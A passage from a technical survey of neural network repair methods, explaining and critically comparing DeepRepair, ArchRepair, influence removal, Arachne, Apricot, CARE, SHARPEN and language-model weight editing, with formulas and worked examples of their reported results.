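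DeepRepair first divides the failures into five clusters and favours those near a cluster's centre as style references. It then makes two altered copies of each training image, combining style transfer with ordinary changes such as rotation and shifting, and minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x; w),\, y\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{JS}\big(f(x; w),\, f(x'; w),\, f(x''; w)\big)$$

Here x is the original image, and x′ and x″ are its altered copies. The first term trains the network to predict correctly on the original. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the network's predictions for all three versions are identical and grows as they differ. β sets the weight of this term. The approach builds on AugMix, a general method that makes altered copies in the same way but without style transfer.

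Yu and colleagues used three CIFAR-10 classifiers and 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and low contrast. They applied each corruption at five strengths to the 10,000 test images, producing 50,000 corrupted images per corruption. For each corruption, they randomly chose 1,000 failures as the repair set and held out the rest, which numbered between about 3,600 and 27,000. The experiments therefore tested whether the repair extends to more failures from the same corruption, produced by the same program.

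Fang and colleagues later repeated the comparison with only 100 failures. The table shows the percentage of held-out failures that the repaired networks got right, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

| Network | AugMix, 1,000 failures | DeepRepair, 1,000 failures | AugMix, 100 failures | DeepRepair, 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 39 | 55 | 26 | 31 |
| DenseNet | 57 | 64 | 26 | 32 |
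| WideResNet | about 70 | 70 | 24 | 32 |

With 1,000 failures, DeepRepair fixed more than half of the held-out failures on average. For single corruptions, the share fixed ranged from 35% for low contrast on AllConvNet to 80% for zoom blur on WideResNet. Most of the improvement came from altering images in general, and style transfer added 16 points on AllConvNet, 7 on DenseNet and almost nothing on WideResNet.

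The lower rates with 100 failures may not be due only to the smaller repair set. Fang and colleagues started from networks trained by the procedure in the AugMix paper, which may already have removed the easier failures. Style transfer still added 5 to 8 points, so it seems to work with few examples. Their method, PatchNAS, adds a small side network that corrects suspicious inputs, without changing the original network. It fixed 34% to 37% of the held-out failures.

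The original network scores 0% on its own failures by definition, but random guessing among ten classes would get 10% right, so 10% is the better baseline for these rates. Yu and colleagues report averages of only 12% to 14% for an earlier repair method, Few-Shot. Fang and colleagues report averages of 22% to 32% for the same method on the same three types of network, using a tenth as many failures. A rival method's score evidently depends a good deal on who runs it and how.

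DeepRepair raised accuracy on clean images for two of the three networks, DenseNet and WideResNet, and did not lower it for the third. Repairing AllConvNet for one corruption also fixed a similar share of its failures on the other corruptions. This helps users, but it suggests that the network mostly learned to tolerate altered images and learned less about the particular corruption.

### Changing the network's structure as well

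The methods so far keep the layout of the layers and change only the weights. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ArchRepair*, also change the structure of one block, a group of consecutive layers. They choose the block with the most neurons that seem responsible for the failures. Inside it, they replace each connection with a mixture of six operations, including no connection, a plain copy and several kinds of filtering:

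$$e(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(a_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(a_{o'})}\; o(x)$$

Each o is an operation, and a_o sets its share of the mixture. Training alternates between updating the block's weights and updating these shares. At the end, ArchRepair keeps the operation with the largest share at each connection and fine-tunes the weights again.

For each repair, Qi and colleagues combined 1,000 failures with the original training data. Repairing ResNet-18, a CIFAR-10 classifier, for one corruption at a time raised average accuracy on the targeted corruption from 69.2% to 77.8%. Accuracy on low-contrast images improved most, from 58.7% to 79.0%, while accuracy on images damaged by JPEG compression fell slightly, from 78.8% to 78.0%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder task with more classes, the average rose only from 13.7% to 14.9%. A network repaired for one corruption usually did better than the original on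 clean images and on the other corruptions.

These scores cover all the corrupted test images outside the repair set, both old failures and images that the network already got right. But a corrupted set contains each photograph at five strengths of corruption. If a foggy picture of a truck is in the repair set, the same picture with thinner or thicker fog may be in the test set. ArchRepair can benefit from this overlap because it trains on the failures directly. DeepRepair uses only their style, so it has much less to gain.

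In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues repaired failures on clean images, again with 1,000 failures from the test set. Accuracy rose on all four CIFAR-10 networks, for instance from 85.00% to 88.29% on ResNet-18. On Tiny-ImageNet it rose by 0.6 to 2.2 points on three networks and fell from 48.73% to 46.84% on the fourth.

The CIFAR-10 gain is hard to interpret because Qi and colleagues say they exclude the 1,000 failures used for repair when they score the repaired network, but do not say whether the original's 85.00% also excludes them. If that figure covers all 10,000 test images, the original got 8,500 right. Its accuracy on the 9,000 images outside the repair set would then be 94.4%, and the repair would have made the network considerably worse. If both figures cover all 10,000 images, the gain of 329 correct answers could come entirely from the repair set. The gain shows generalization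 only if both figures exclude the 1,000 failures, in which case the original's accuracy on the full test set would have been only 76.5%. The ambiguity matters much less for the corruptions, because removing 1,000 failures from 50,000 images would raise the original's average only from 69.2% to 70.7%.

### Removing the training examples behind a failure

All these repairs add to the training data. Tanno and colleagues consider training data that already contains something harmful, such as wrong labels. They look for the examples that caused a given set of failures and then remove those examples' influence from the network.

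To find them, they first let the network learn the failures F while discouraging changes to important weights. In its simplest form, the method minimises

$$\sum_{x \in F} \ell\big(f(x; w),\, y\big) + \frac{N}{2}\sum_{j} I_j\,\big(w_j - \hat{w}_j\big)^2$$

The first term is the loss on the failures. In the second, ŵ_j is the original value of weight j, N is the number of training examples, and I_j estimates how strongly the network's predictions on the training data depend on that weight. The more those predictions depend on a weight, the larger the penalty for changing it by a given amount. The penalty comes from elastic weight consolidation, a method for teaching a network new tasks without erasing old ones.

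Call the resulting weights w_F. Each training example z then gets a score:

$$r(z) = \ell(z; w_F) - \ell(z; \hat{w})$$

A positive score means that the network fits the training example z worse after learning the failures, so z conflicts with them. Suppose the network reads some 7s as 1s because someone labelled several training 7s as "1". Learning the correct answer for the failures raises the loss on those mislabelled images, which moves them to the top of the list. The method trains on the failures only once to score the whole training set. This took about eight minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with more than two hours for an older method that retraces the training process.

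Let C be the set of examples with the worst scores. To remove their influence, Tanno and colleagues return to the original weights and minimise

$$-\sum_{z \in C} \ell(z; w) + \frac{N}{2}\sum_{j} I_j\,\big(w_j - \hat{w}_j\big)^2$$

The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the network does worse on the harmful examples, and the penalty again protects the rest. A simpler alternative is to fine-tune the network on the training data without C, but this requires having that data. Tanno and colleagues treat the results of this fine-tuning as an upper bound for methods that remove influence directly. On MNIST, their method came much closer to that bound than an earlier removal method did.

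Tanno and colleagues tested the method by swapping some training labels between similar classes, such as 1 and 7 or cats and dogs. They used half of the misclassified test images to find C and held out the other half. They also measured accuracy on the images the original network had classified correctly, which gives the break rate directly. Their method found the swapped labels sooner than three rival ways of choosing C. Fine-tuning without its choice of C also fixed the most held-out failures, without lowering accuracy on the other images.

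The method needs few failures. On MNIST, about 20 were enough to choose a set C of training examples whose removal fixed more held-out failures than removing every example with a swapped label. The original data evidently contained other harmful examples, including a handwritten 3 labelled as a 5. With so few failures, though, the repaired network lost more accuracy on images it had classified correctly before.

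The harmful training examples are not always the ones that look suspicious. In another test, Tanno and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the training images in four classes. Their method mostly passed over the noisy images and identified ambiguous images from other classes as harmful. Removing the ambiguous images fixed more failures than removing the noisy ones.

In the main test, the researchers had planted the cause of the failures themselves, so there were harmful examples to find. A network that fails in fog because it was never trained on fog has no harmful example to remove and needs new data of the kind that HUDD or DeepRepair supplies. In a preliminary experiment, Tanno and colleagues combined the two approaches by fine-tuning on both the cleaned training data and the failures. This balanced fixing held-out failures and keeping old answers better than using either alone.

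## How Arachne searches for a weight patch

Every method described so far trains the network further by gradient descent, and most adjust all its weights. Sohn and colleagues' Arachne changes only about a dozen weights. It uses the failures and a set of inputs that the network already classifies correctly, but no training data. It first chooses which weights to change, then searches for better values by trial and error, much as GenProg searches for edits to a program.

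### Choosing the weights

Even a small network has tens of thousands of weights, far too many to search over, so Arachne narrows them down with two measurements. Gradient loss is the size of ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss on the failures. It shows how quickly that loss would change if the weight w changed slightly. Forward impact measures how much the weight contributes to the output as things stand. For a weight w_ij that connects neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, it is

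$$\frac{o_i\, w_{ij}}{\sum_{l} o_l\, w_{lj}} \cdot \frac{\partial O}{\partial o'_j}$$

where o_i is the average output of neuron i, o′_j is the output of neuron j and O is the network's final output. The fraction is the share of neuron j's input that arrives through this weight, and the second factor is how strongly neuron j affects the final output.

A weight that matters for the failures may matter just as much for correct answers, and changing it would then do damage. Arachne therefore takes both measurements twice, once on the failures and once on an equally large random sample of correct inputs, and combines each pair into a score:

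$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{value on failures}}{1 + \text{value on correct inputs}}$$

Suppose weight A has a gradient loss of 3 on the failures and 0.2 on the correct inputs, while weight B has 4 and 3. A scores 3/1.2 = 2.5 and B scores 4/4 = 1, so A ranks higher, as it should. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also makes the ranking depend on scale. If all four values were a hundred times smaller, A would score 0.030 and B 0.039, so B would rank higher, because the correct inputs hardly affect the ranking when the values are well below 1.

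Each weight now has two scores, and Arachne keeps the weights on the Pareto front. A weight is on the front if no other weight beats it on both scores. For example, a weight with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 rules out one with 0.5 and 0.4, but not one with 0.2 and 0.8. This avoids having to decide how much gradient loss should count relative to forward impact.

It also means that the developer can't set the number of weights. The front contained 11.6 weights on average for a CIFAR-10 classifier, 7.6 for a classifier of Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and 14.3 for one of GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes). These numbers are probably a poor guide to how many weights cause the failures. If the two scores were unrelated, the front of a network with n weights would contain about ln n + 0.58 of them on average. That gives about 12 for the Fashion-MNIST network, which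 has 79,400 weights, and only about five more for a network with a hundred times as many.

To test how well Arachne chooses weights, Sohn and colleagues picked one weight at random from those with an above-average gradient and added noise to it until the network's answer changed on at least 0.1% of the test inputs. They did this 30 times per dataset and checked how high Arachne ranked the corrupted weight. On the clothing network, the corrupted weight outranked 99.45% of the others on average, compared with 92.37% when weights were ranked by gradient loss alone. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 99.47% and 98.80%, and on traffic signs both methods were close to perfect.

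An average score of 99.45% doesn't show that the corrupted weight is usually among the eight or so that Arachne changes. It means that 0.55% of the 79,400 weights outrank the corrupted one on average, which gives it an average rank of about 440. A few bad runs could account for much of that average. Natural failures are also harder, because many weights contribute to them together.

### Searching for new values

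A candidate patch is a list of new values, one for each chosen weight. Arachne searches for a good patch with differential evolution, an algorithm that keeps a population of candidates and builds new ones from the differences between existing ones. Arachne uses a population of 100 and draws each starting value from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of all the weights in the same layer. The starting values are therefore plausible for that layer, but they may not be close to the chosen weights' trained values.

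In each generation, the algorithm tries to replace every candidate X in turn:

1. It picks three other candidates, X₁, X₂ and X₃, at random.
2. For each weight i, it computes a new value, v_i = x₁,ᵢ + F(x₂,ᵢ − x₃,ᵢ). F is a random number between 0.5 and 1, drawn afresh for each generation.
3. It builds a trial candidate V by taking each new value with a probability of 70% and otherwise keeping X's value. At least one weight always gets its new value.
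4. It puts V's values into the network and measures the fitness, a score for how well the patched network does on the repair set. V replaces X if its fitness is at least as high.

(The paper's pseudocode prints a plus sign between x₂ and x₃. Its equation has the minus sign that the algorithm needs.)

Take a patch of two weights with invented values. Let X = (0.10, −0.40), X₁ = (0.20, −0.10), X₂ = (0.50, 0.00), X₃ = (0.10, 0.30) and F = 0.6. The new values are

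$$v_1 = 0.20 + 0.6\,(0.50 - 0.10) = 0.44$$

$$v_2 = -0.10 + 0.6\,(0.00 - 0.30) = -0.28$$

Suppose the random draw takes the new value for the first weight and keeps the old one for the second. The trial candidate is then V = (0.44, −0.40). The steps come from differences between candidates, so they are large while the population is spread out and shrink as it gathers around a good solution. The search stops after 100 generations, or sooner if the best candidate stays the same for ten in a row.

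Nothing in this procedure needs a gradient, so the fitness can count right answers directly. Let P be the correct inputs and F the failures in the repair set (not the F of the update rule). The fitness of a candidate X is

$$\text{fitness}(X) = \sum_{i \in P} s_i(X) + \alpha \sum_{i \in F} s_i(X)$$

where s_i is 1 if the patched network classifies input i correctly and 1/(1 + ℓ_i) if it doesn't, ℓ_i being the loss. A wrong answer thus earns partial credit for being nearly right, which guides the search towards fixing it. A right answer earns exactly 1 however confident it is, so the search gains nothing by making right answers more confident. For the same reason, it loses nothing by pushing a correct input to the very edge of being misclassified.

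The parameter α, which defaults to 10, sets how much a failure counts relative to a correct input. In the example with 100 correct inputs and 5 failures, we assume every wrong answer has a loss of 1, so each scores 0.5. With X, the network gets 98 of the correct inputs and 1 of the failures right, and with V it gets 94 and 3 right.

$$\text{fitness}(X) = (98 + 2 \times 0.5) + 10\,(1 + 4 \times 0.5) = 129$$

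$$\text{fitness}(V) = (94 + 6 \times 0.5) + 10\,(3 + 2 \times 0.5) = 137$$

V replaces X even though V gets 97 of the 105 inputs right and X gets 99. If all the losses are equal, a search with the default settings will accept up to ten broken inputs for every failure it fixes.

Arachne replaces a candidate patch only with one that is at least as fit, so the population never becomes less fit than it was at the start. But the paper doesn't describe including the original weights in the starting population, so the search can end with a patch that performs worse than the original weights.

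An earlier version of Arachne, presented in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), considered only weights leading into the final layer and measured them on the failures alone. It searched with particle swarm optimization, in which each candidate moves through the space of possible values towards both the best point it has found and the best point any candidate has found. This version reduced the most frequent error of a CIFAR-10 classifier by 27.5%. *NeuRecover* (2022), which presents a later repair method, describes Arachne in this older form, so results reported for "Arachne" don't all concern the same algorithm.

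### Repairing a mixture of failures

In their first repair experiment, Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne a random tenth of each network's test-set failures, regardless of the type of error. For CIFAR-10, this was 277 images. They repeated the experiment 30 times with different random samples, and the table gives the averages. The net change is the number of correct answers on the whole test set after the repair minus the number before.

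| Dataset | Repaired, of the failures used | Repaired, of all failures | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8% | 7.4% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.7% | 4.2% | 0.7% | −17.2 |
| Traffic signs | 13.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% | +7.5 |

The paper gives the CIFAR-10 break rate as 0.31% in its text and 0.3% in its summary of the experiment, but its table has 0.031, or 3.1%. Only the table can be right, because the reported result is a net loss of 14 correct answers. The network got 7,249 of 10,000 test images right and 2,751 wrong, so repairing 7.4% of the failures adds about 204 correct answers. Breaking 0.31% of the correct inputs would remove only about 22, for a net gain of about 180. Breaking 3.1% removes about 225, for a net loss of about 21, which is close to the reported figure.

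The column for all failures includes the tenth that Arachne used. Without those, the repair rates on held-out failures are about 7.0%, 3.7% and 6.2%, roughly half the rates on the failures Arachne was given. The break rates may be too low, because the search in this experiment used correct inputs from the entire test set to limit damage, and the researchers then measured the damage on those same inputs.

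Choosing the weights well mattered. When Sohn and colleagues selected the same number of CIFAR-10 weights by gradient loss alone, the search repaired more of the failures it was given (13.6%) but broke 5.9% of the correct inputs, so the network lost 103 correct answers overall. With randomly chosen weights, the search repaired 1.7% and broke 0.1%. The network then had nine more correct answers than before, which made its overall accuracy higher than with Arachne.

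A dozen weights can't do much about hundreds of unrelated errors, and Sohn and colleagues intended Arachne for something narrower.

### Repairing one kind of error

The main experiment targeted one kind of error at a time, such as cats misclassified as dogs. Sohn and colleagues split each test set in half. They gave Arachne all the errors of the chosen kind and the correctly classified inputs from one half, then measured the patch's effect on the other half. They repeated this for the 30 most frequent kinds of error in each dataset. All the failures were ordinary test images, not images from a test generator.

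| Most frequent error | Repaired, failures used | Repaired, held-out failures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: cats called dogs | 83% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST: shirts called T-shirts | 75% | 59% |
| Traffic signs: limit of 100 km/h read as 120 | 53% | 47% |

These rates are far higher than those for the mixture, and most of the improvement carries over to images not used for the repair. For the ten most frequent CIFAR-10 errors, the rate on held-out failures ranged from 47% to 78%. Repairs were less reliable for traffic signs because Arachne had at most 17 examples of each kind of error to learn from. It completely failed to repair two of the ten most frequent kinds of traffic-sign error.

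One of those two failures has a negative repair rate, −8% on the failures used and −15% on the held-out ones. A count of repaired images can't be negative, so the rates in the table must measure the drop in the number of errors of that kind, and here that number rose. By this measure, a cat that the original network called a dog and the patched network calls a frog counts as repaired, even though the answer is still wrong.

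Arachne also worked on a text classifier, which Sohn and colleagues trained to label tweets about American airlines as positive, negative or neutral. They targeted its most frequent error, labelling negative tweets as neutral, and the patch reduced that error on both halves of the data. The human labellers had been more confident about the tweets the patch corrected than about those it left wrong. Sohn and colleagues take this as a sign that Arachne repairs clear cases and leaves ambiguous ones.

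### Moving a boundary

A patch could achieve a 71% repair rate on held-out failures just by moving the boundary between cats and dogs, without making the network any better at telling them apart. Let z_cat and z_dog be the network's scores for the two classes, and suppose a patch raises the difference z_cat − z_dog by the same amount b on every image. This corrects every cat that the network had classified as a dog by a margin smaller than b, including those in the held-out half. But the network now also misclassifies every dog that it had recognised by a margin smaller than b. In the extreme case, a network that never outputs "dog" makes no cat-called-dog errors on any set of images.

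The two cases have similar repair rates but differ in accuracy on dogs. Sohn and colleagues report this in an experiment on α, using the most frequent error in each dataset. With α at 10, accuracy on the held-out half of CIFAR-10 rose by 40 percentage points for cats and fell by 37 for dogs. On Fashion-MNIST, it rose by 19 points for shirts and fell by 24 for T-shirts. With α at 1, accuracy rose by only 5.7 points for cats and fell by 3.8 for dogs, and it changed by less than a point for both clothing classes.

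The 40-point gain for cats is larger than the targeted errors can explain. The repair rates imply that the network misclassified about 104 cats as dogs in each half of the test set, which contains about 500 cats. Correcting all of these errors would raise accuracy on cats by 21 points. At least 19 points must come from cats that the network had misclassified as other things, such as frogs or deer. The patch seems to have made the network more likely to output "cat" in general.

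Arachne also used a separate patch to reduce the opposite error, dogs classified as cats, by 57% on held-out images. If each patch mainly moves the boundary between cats and dogs, the two patches move it in opposite directions, and applying both would undo much of each one's effect. Sohn and colleagues tested the patches one at a time.

A developer could move the boundary manually by adding a constant to the cat score and choosing its size on the repair set. This requires tuning one number, without searching over weights. Sohn and colleagues didn't compare Arachne with this natural baseline, so their experiments don't show whether the search gives a better trade-off between accuracy on cats and accuracy on dogs than the constant would.

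The gender classifier shows the same pattern, and its errors matter more. Sohn and colleagues trained a network to classify portraits as male or female on a dataset in which only 22% of the pictures show women, and its error rate was much higher for women. They gave Arachne 18 misclassified pictures of women as failures and set α to 2. On held-out pictures, the error rate for women fell from 13.2% to 11.5%, while the error rate for men rose from 2.7% to 5.6%. If the held-out half, about 660 pictures, has the same mix of men and women as the full dataset, the patched network misclassified two or three fewer women and about 15 more men. The gap between the two error rates shrank from 10.5 points to 5.9, but more than half of that reduction came from the network getting worse on men.

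Sohn and colleagues acknowledge these trade-offs, writing that Arachne is meant to complement training and that some errors are urgent enough to fix even if overall accuracy falls. The 2019 paper describes its patches as a stopgap until someone can retrain the network properly. This is a good argument when one error is much more dangerous than its opposite, as when a network reads stop signs as speed limits. Moving that boundary could be right even if the network misread ten more speed limit signs for every stop sign corrected. The argument is weaker for the gender classifier, since misclassifying a man is no less serious than misclassifying a woman. Sohn and colleagues still call fairness an ideal use for Arachne because, they argue, a developer may need to rebalance a network quickly.

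### Arachne against Apricot

Sohn and colleagues compared Arachne with Apricot, a 2019 repair method that aims to raise a network's overall accuracy. Apricot first trains several copies of the network, each on a different part of the training data. When the original network gets an input wrong, some copies usually get it right. Apricot moves the original's weights towards those of the copies that were right and away from those that were wrong. It then trains the network a little further and repeats the process.

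The comparison used the three most frequent errors of each of five networks, three of which were for CIFAR-10. On average, Arachne removed 61.3% of the held-out errors and Apricot removed 10.2%. Arachne took 2 to 23 minutes, while Apricot took from an hour and a half to more than nine hours.

Apricot was at a disadvantage in several ways, however. Sohn and colleagues changed it to adjust weights only for the targeted error, which its designers hadn't intended. To save time, they cut its additional training from 20 epochs to five and stopped it after 100 batches without improvement. They ran Apricot once per error and Arachne 30 times. Apricot changed nothing on two of the CIFAR-10 networks, where accuracy stayed exactly the same. Those two networks account for six of the 15 results, all zero, and Apricot averaged about 17% on the other nine. The early stopping may have caused the zeros. Sohn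 and colleagues' explanation is that Apricot's original experiments used networks that weren't fully trained and so were easier to improve.

Arachne lowered overall test accuracy in 13 of the 15 cases, by up to 2.4 points. Apricot raised it by 1.2 to 2.3 points on the third CIFAR-10 network, the only one of the three that Apricot changed.

A second baseline used gradient descent to retrain only the weights Arachne had chosen, with the failures weighted by α. It almost never changed the number of errors. Sohn and colleagues suggest that gradient descent gets stuck where differential evolution doesn't. But they didn't fine-tune the whole network on the same failures, which a developer without Arachne would probably try first.

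You et al. compared the two methods independently. They gave each method failures of every kind at once and ran Apricot at full length, with 20 copies of the network. The table shows the share of held-out failures each method repaired and how long it took.

| Dataset | Arachne | Apricot | Time, Arachne | Time, Apricot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.7% | 74.0% | 1 minute | 14 hours |
| UTKFace (faces) | 1.9% | 20.4% | 78 minutes | 135 hours |
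| CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 36.9% | 19 minutes | 227 hours |
| CIFAR-10S (partly grey images) | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1 minute | 147 hours |
| ImageNet | 0.3% | accuracy fell by over 10% | 8 hours | not given |

Here Apricot wins clearly on three of the five datasets. This reversal is less of a contradiction than it looks, because the study by You and colleagues set out to improve the networks generally, which is Apricot's purpose, whereas Sohn and colleagues set out to remove one kind of error, which is Arachne's. Arachne's 5.4% on CIFAR-10 is also close to the roughly 7% its designers obtained on held-out failures when they gave it a random mixture. Besides taking computing time, Apricot's repairs on CIFAR-10 broke about 6% of the inputs that the network had classified correctly, against about 0.9% for Arachne. Both methods slightly lowered overall accuracy there.

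### Too few weights for a large network

Most of Arachne's good results come from very small networks. The CIFAR-10 classifier with the 71% repair rate has a single convolutional layer (which applies the same small filters across the whole image) and an accuracy of 72.5%. In tests by You and colleagues on a 249-layer ImageNet classifier, Arachne repaired one failure in 300.

The size of the network may not be the only reason, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the failures were again a mixture. *RepTran* gives a better test, because it targets one kind of error at a time on a large network. The network is a vision Transformer with an accuracy of 91% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 86% on Tiny-ImageNet. Arachne received 14 to 56 failures for each of 18 kinds of error, and chose an average of 11 weights from the 4.7 million in one part of the final block. The patches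 repaired 17.1% of the held-out failures and broke 0.2% of the correct inputs. Changing 11 random weights repaired only 0.5% of the failures, so Arachne had found weights that matter, but not enough of them.

The researchers then dropped the Pareto front and took the weights with the highest average of Arachne's two scores, which let them choose how many weights to use. They judged the results by a combined score that is 1 when a patch repairs every targeted failure and breaks nothing. With 11 weights, this version scored 0.26 on CIFAR-100 and 0.31 on Tiny-ImageNet. With 236 weights, it scored 0.85 and 0.79, which corresponds to repairing roughly three quarters and two thirds of the held-out failures. Adding more weights helped only a little. Arachne's two scores therefore remain useful on a large network, and the low repair rate came mostly from using the Pareto front to select weights.

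In the same experiments, varying α between 1 and 10 made no significant difference, although it had made a large one for Sohn and colleagues. A change in the fitness function probably explains this. Arachne's formula adds up the individual scores, whereas *RepTran* averages the scores over the correct inputs and over the failures before adding the two averages. With about 9,100 correct inputs and at most 33 failures on CIFAR-100, this means each failure counts as much as 275 or more correct inputs even when α is 1. Raising α to 10 strengthens a bias towards fixing failures that is already large. A developer who wants to protect correct answers under *RepTran*'s formula would need an α far below 1.

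## Other ways to choose and write a weight patch

Every weight patch requires choosing which weights to change and how to find their new values. Arachne ranks individual weights, then searches for new values by differential evolution. Other methods rank whole neurons or search differently, and since November 2026 researchers have also used large language models for both steps.

### CARE forces a neuron's output

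Arachne's gradient loss estimates what would happen if a weight changed very slightly. CARE, the method in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (2022), makes a large change and measures the result. It forces one neuron to output a fixed value β, whatever its inputs, and lets the later layers compute as usual. The neuron's causal effect is

$$\text{effect}(v, \beta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \mid do(v = \beta)\,\big] - \text{baseline}$$

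Here v is the neuron's output, y measures the misbehaviour (for example, the score of a wrong class), and the average is over many inputs. The notation do(v = β) means that CARE sets the neuron's output to β, rather than selecting inputs that happen to produce that value. The baseline is a reference value for y, such as its average over all settings of the neuron.

Suppose two neurons, A and B, are both highly active whenever a network misclassifies a stop sign. Setting A to zero lowers the wrong class's score from 8 to 2, while setting B to zero leaves it at 8. This shows that only A contributes to the error, which could not be determined from activity alone. CARE uses such interventions to find the neurons with the largest effects, then adjusts their weights using particle swarm optimization, which Arachne's 2019 version also used.

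Testing neurons one at a time can miss those that cause an error. If neurons A and B can each produce the error alone, it remains when either is forced to zero, so both look harmless. Testing this way can also be slow, because the network has to run again for every neuron and every value tested.

### SHARPEN compares a faulty network with a clean one

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, describe SHARPEN, which ranks neurons by an approximation of their Shapley values. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. It imagines the players joining one by one, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over all possible orders:

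$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\,g(\text{players before } j, \text{ and } j) - g(\text{players before } j)\,\big]$$

where g is what a group achieves and n is the number of players. Take two neurons that can each raise a wrong class's score by 6, with no further increase when both are active. Whichever joins first adds 6 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of 3. Switching them off one at a time would have given both an effect of zero.

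A real network has far too many orders to evaluate them all, so SHARPEN uses Deep SHAP. This method approximates the values in one backward pass by treating each nonlinear step as linear relative to some reference inputs.

A neuron can contribute a great deal to an output without being at fault, so SHARPEN compares two networks. Its main example is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network output a class of the attacker's choosing whenever the image contains a certain trigger, such as a small patch of pixels. SHARPEN gives the same triggered image to the backdoored network and to a clean one, and scores each neuron j by how much its contribution differs:

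$$C(j) = \big|\,S_{\text{faulty}}(j) - S_{\text{clean}}(j)\,\big|$$

It averages these differences over each layer, picks the layers with the highest averages, and selects the top-scoring neurons within them.

SHARPEN finds new weights with the CMA-ES algorithm. It draws a batch of candidate changes from a normal distribution initially centred on no change, scores them, then moves the centre towards the best ones and reshapes the distribution. If the good candidates tend to raise one weight while lowering another, later candidates will more often do both. The score penalises remaining misbehaviour, lost accuracy on clean inputs, large weight changes, and activity on faulty inputs that differs from the original network's activity on clean ones.

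Sun and colleagues scored each repair by subtracting the percentage of accuracy it lost from the percentage by which it reduced the fault. For example, SHARPEN reduced one backdoor's success rate by 99.12% and the network's accuracy by 0.60%, for a score of 98.52. A repair that also raises accuracy can score above 100. The table gives average scores over several attacks, networks or protected groups.

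| Task | SHARPEN | Best earlier method | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, VGG13 | 97.8 | APRNN, 93.2 | 4.6 |
| Backdoors, ResNet18 | 104.6 | INNER, 94.0 | 10.6 |
| Backdoors, VGG16 | 86.6 | APRNN, 83.1 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial images | 96.9 | CARE, 91.1 | 5.8 |
| Unfairness | 76.2 | IDNN, 64.4 | 11.8 |

SHARPEN leads on every average, mainly because it is consistent. At least one other method scored higher in five of the nine individual backdoor tests. In one test on VGG16, SHARPEN removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy from about 91% to 80%. The largest backdoor margin was also calculated from a faulty number, because INNER's reported accuracy gain would take ResNet18 to 104%. Correcting this error would lower INNER's average, so SHARPEN's lead there may be larger than reported.

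SHARPEN was also much faster. On VGG16 it took about three minutes, while CARE took eleven hours, mostly for localization, and removed less than 2% of any backdoor. CARE did well on the two other backdoored networks, so its failure on VGG16 may be due more to its setup than to the method.

The choice of neurons mattered more than the choice of optimizer. When Sun and colleagues replaced CMA-ES with RACOS, unfairness fell by 87% on average instead of 78%, but the accuracy loss rose from 1.8% to 3.0%. They prefer CMA-ES for its balance between fairness and accuracy, although RACOS would score 8 points higher on their own measure.

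This approach is limited because it needs a clean network. In the backdoor tests, the clean network was the same network before the researchers trained it further on poisoned images. A developer who still had that version could go back to it, unless the later training had also taught the network something worth keeping. Ordinary misclassifications are harder to repair this way, because there may never have been a version of the network without them.

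### A cause or a convenient place to push

A network's behaviour doesn't determine which of its weights is at fault. Take a network with two weights in a row:

$$f(x) = w_2\, w_1\, x, \qquad w_1 = 2,\; w_2 = 3$$

A network that multiplies its input x by w₁ = 2 and then by w₂ = 3 outputs 6x. If someone damages it by changing w₁ to 1, it outputs 3x. Setting w₁ back to 2 repairs the network, and so does raising w₂ to 6. The two repaired networks give the same output for every input, so no test can distinguish the one whose damaged weight was restored. Real networks are more complex, but a later layer can often compensate for a fault in an earlier one.

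When Sohn and colleagues planted a fault in one weight, Arachne ranked that weight above more than 99% of the others, on average. SHARPEN's backdoor experiment is similar, because further training added the backdoor and researchers can compare the network with the clean one to see what changed. These results are good evidence that a method can find damage whose location researchers already know, but they don't establish that the damaged spot is the best place for a repair.

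Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether causal tracing finds the best layers to edit in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using facts stored in the language model GPT-J. Causal tracing garbles the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then restores the undamaged activity at one layer and measures how far the right answer recovers. Layers with a large recovery seem to hold the fact. The researchers then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a different answer. They found almost no relationship between a layer's recovery and how well editing that layer worked. Knowing which layer they had edited predicted success far better. They also tried several other definitions of a successful edit, and tracing helped slightly with one.

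A repair method can be good at finding faults and still choose poor places for a patch, or the reverse. Running the same optimizer on other neurons is a more useful check for repair. SHARPEN reduced a backdoor's success rate by 99.1% when it changed the neurons it had selected, but by only 0.5% when it changed randomly chosen ones. On a small network that predicts income, changing the selected neurons reduced racial unfairness by 91%, compared with 36% for random neurons. These results show that SHARPEN finds places where a change has the desired effect, whether or not the fault originated there.

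### Language models that edit weights

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both choose and write the patch. In their approach, which they call weight-space programming, a language model reads a network's weights, works out what they compute, and writes new ones without gradient descent. One experiment used a network driving a simulated car that had to back up before jumping a ramp. The network had failed in all 256 test episodes. According to Maier's (2026) review of the experiments, *Weight-Space Programming*, Astra rewrote 3.5% of the network's weights in a single reply, without any tools, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 episodes.

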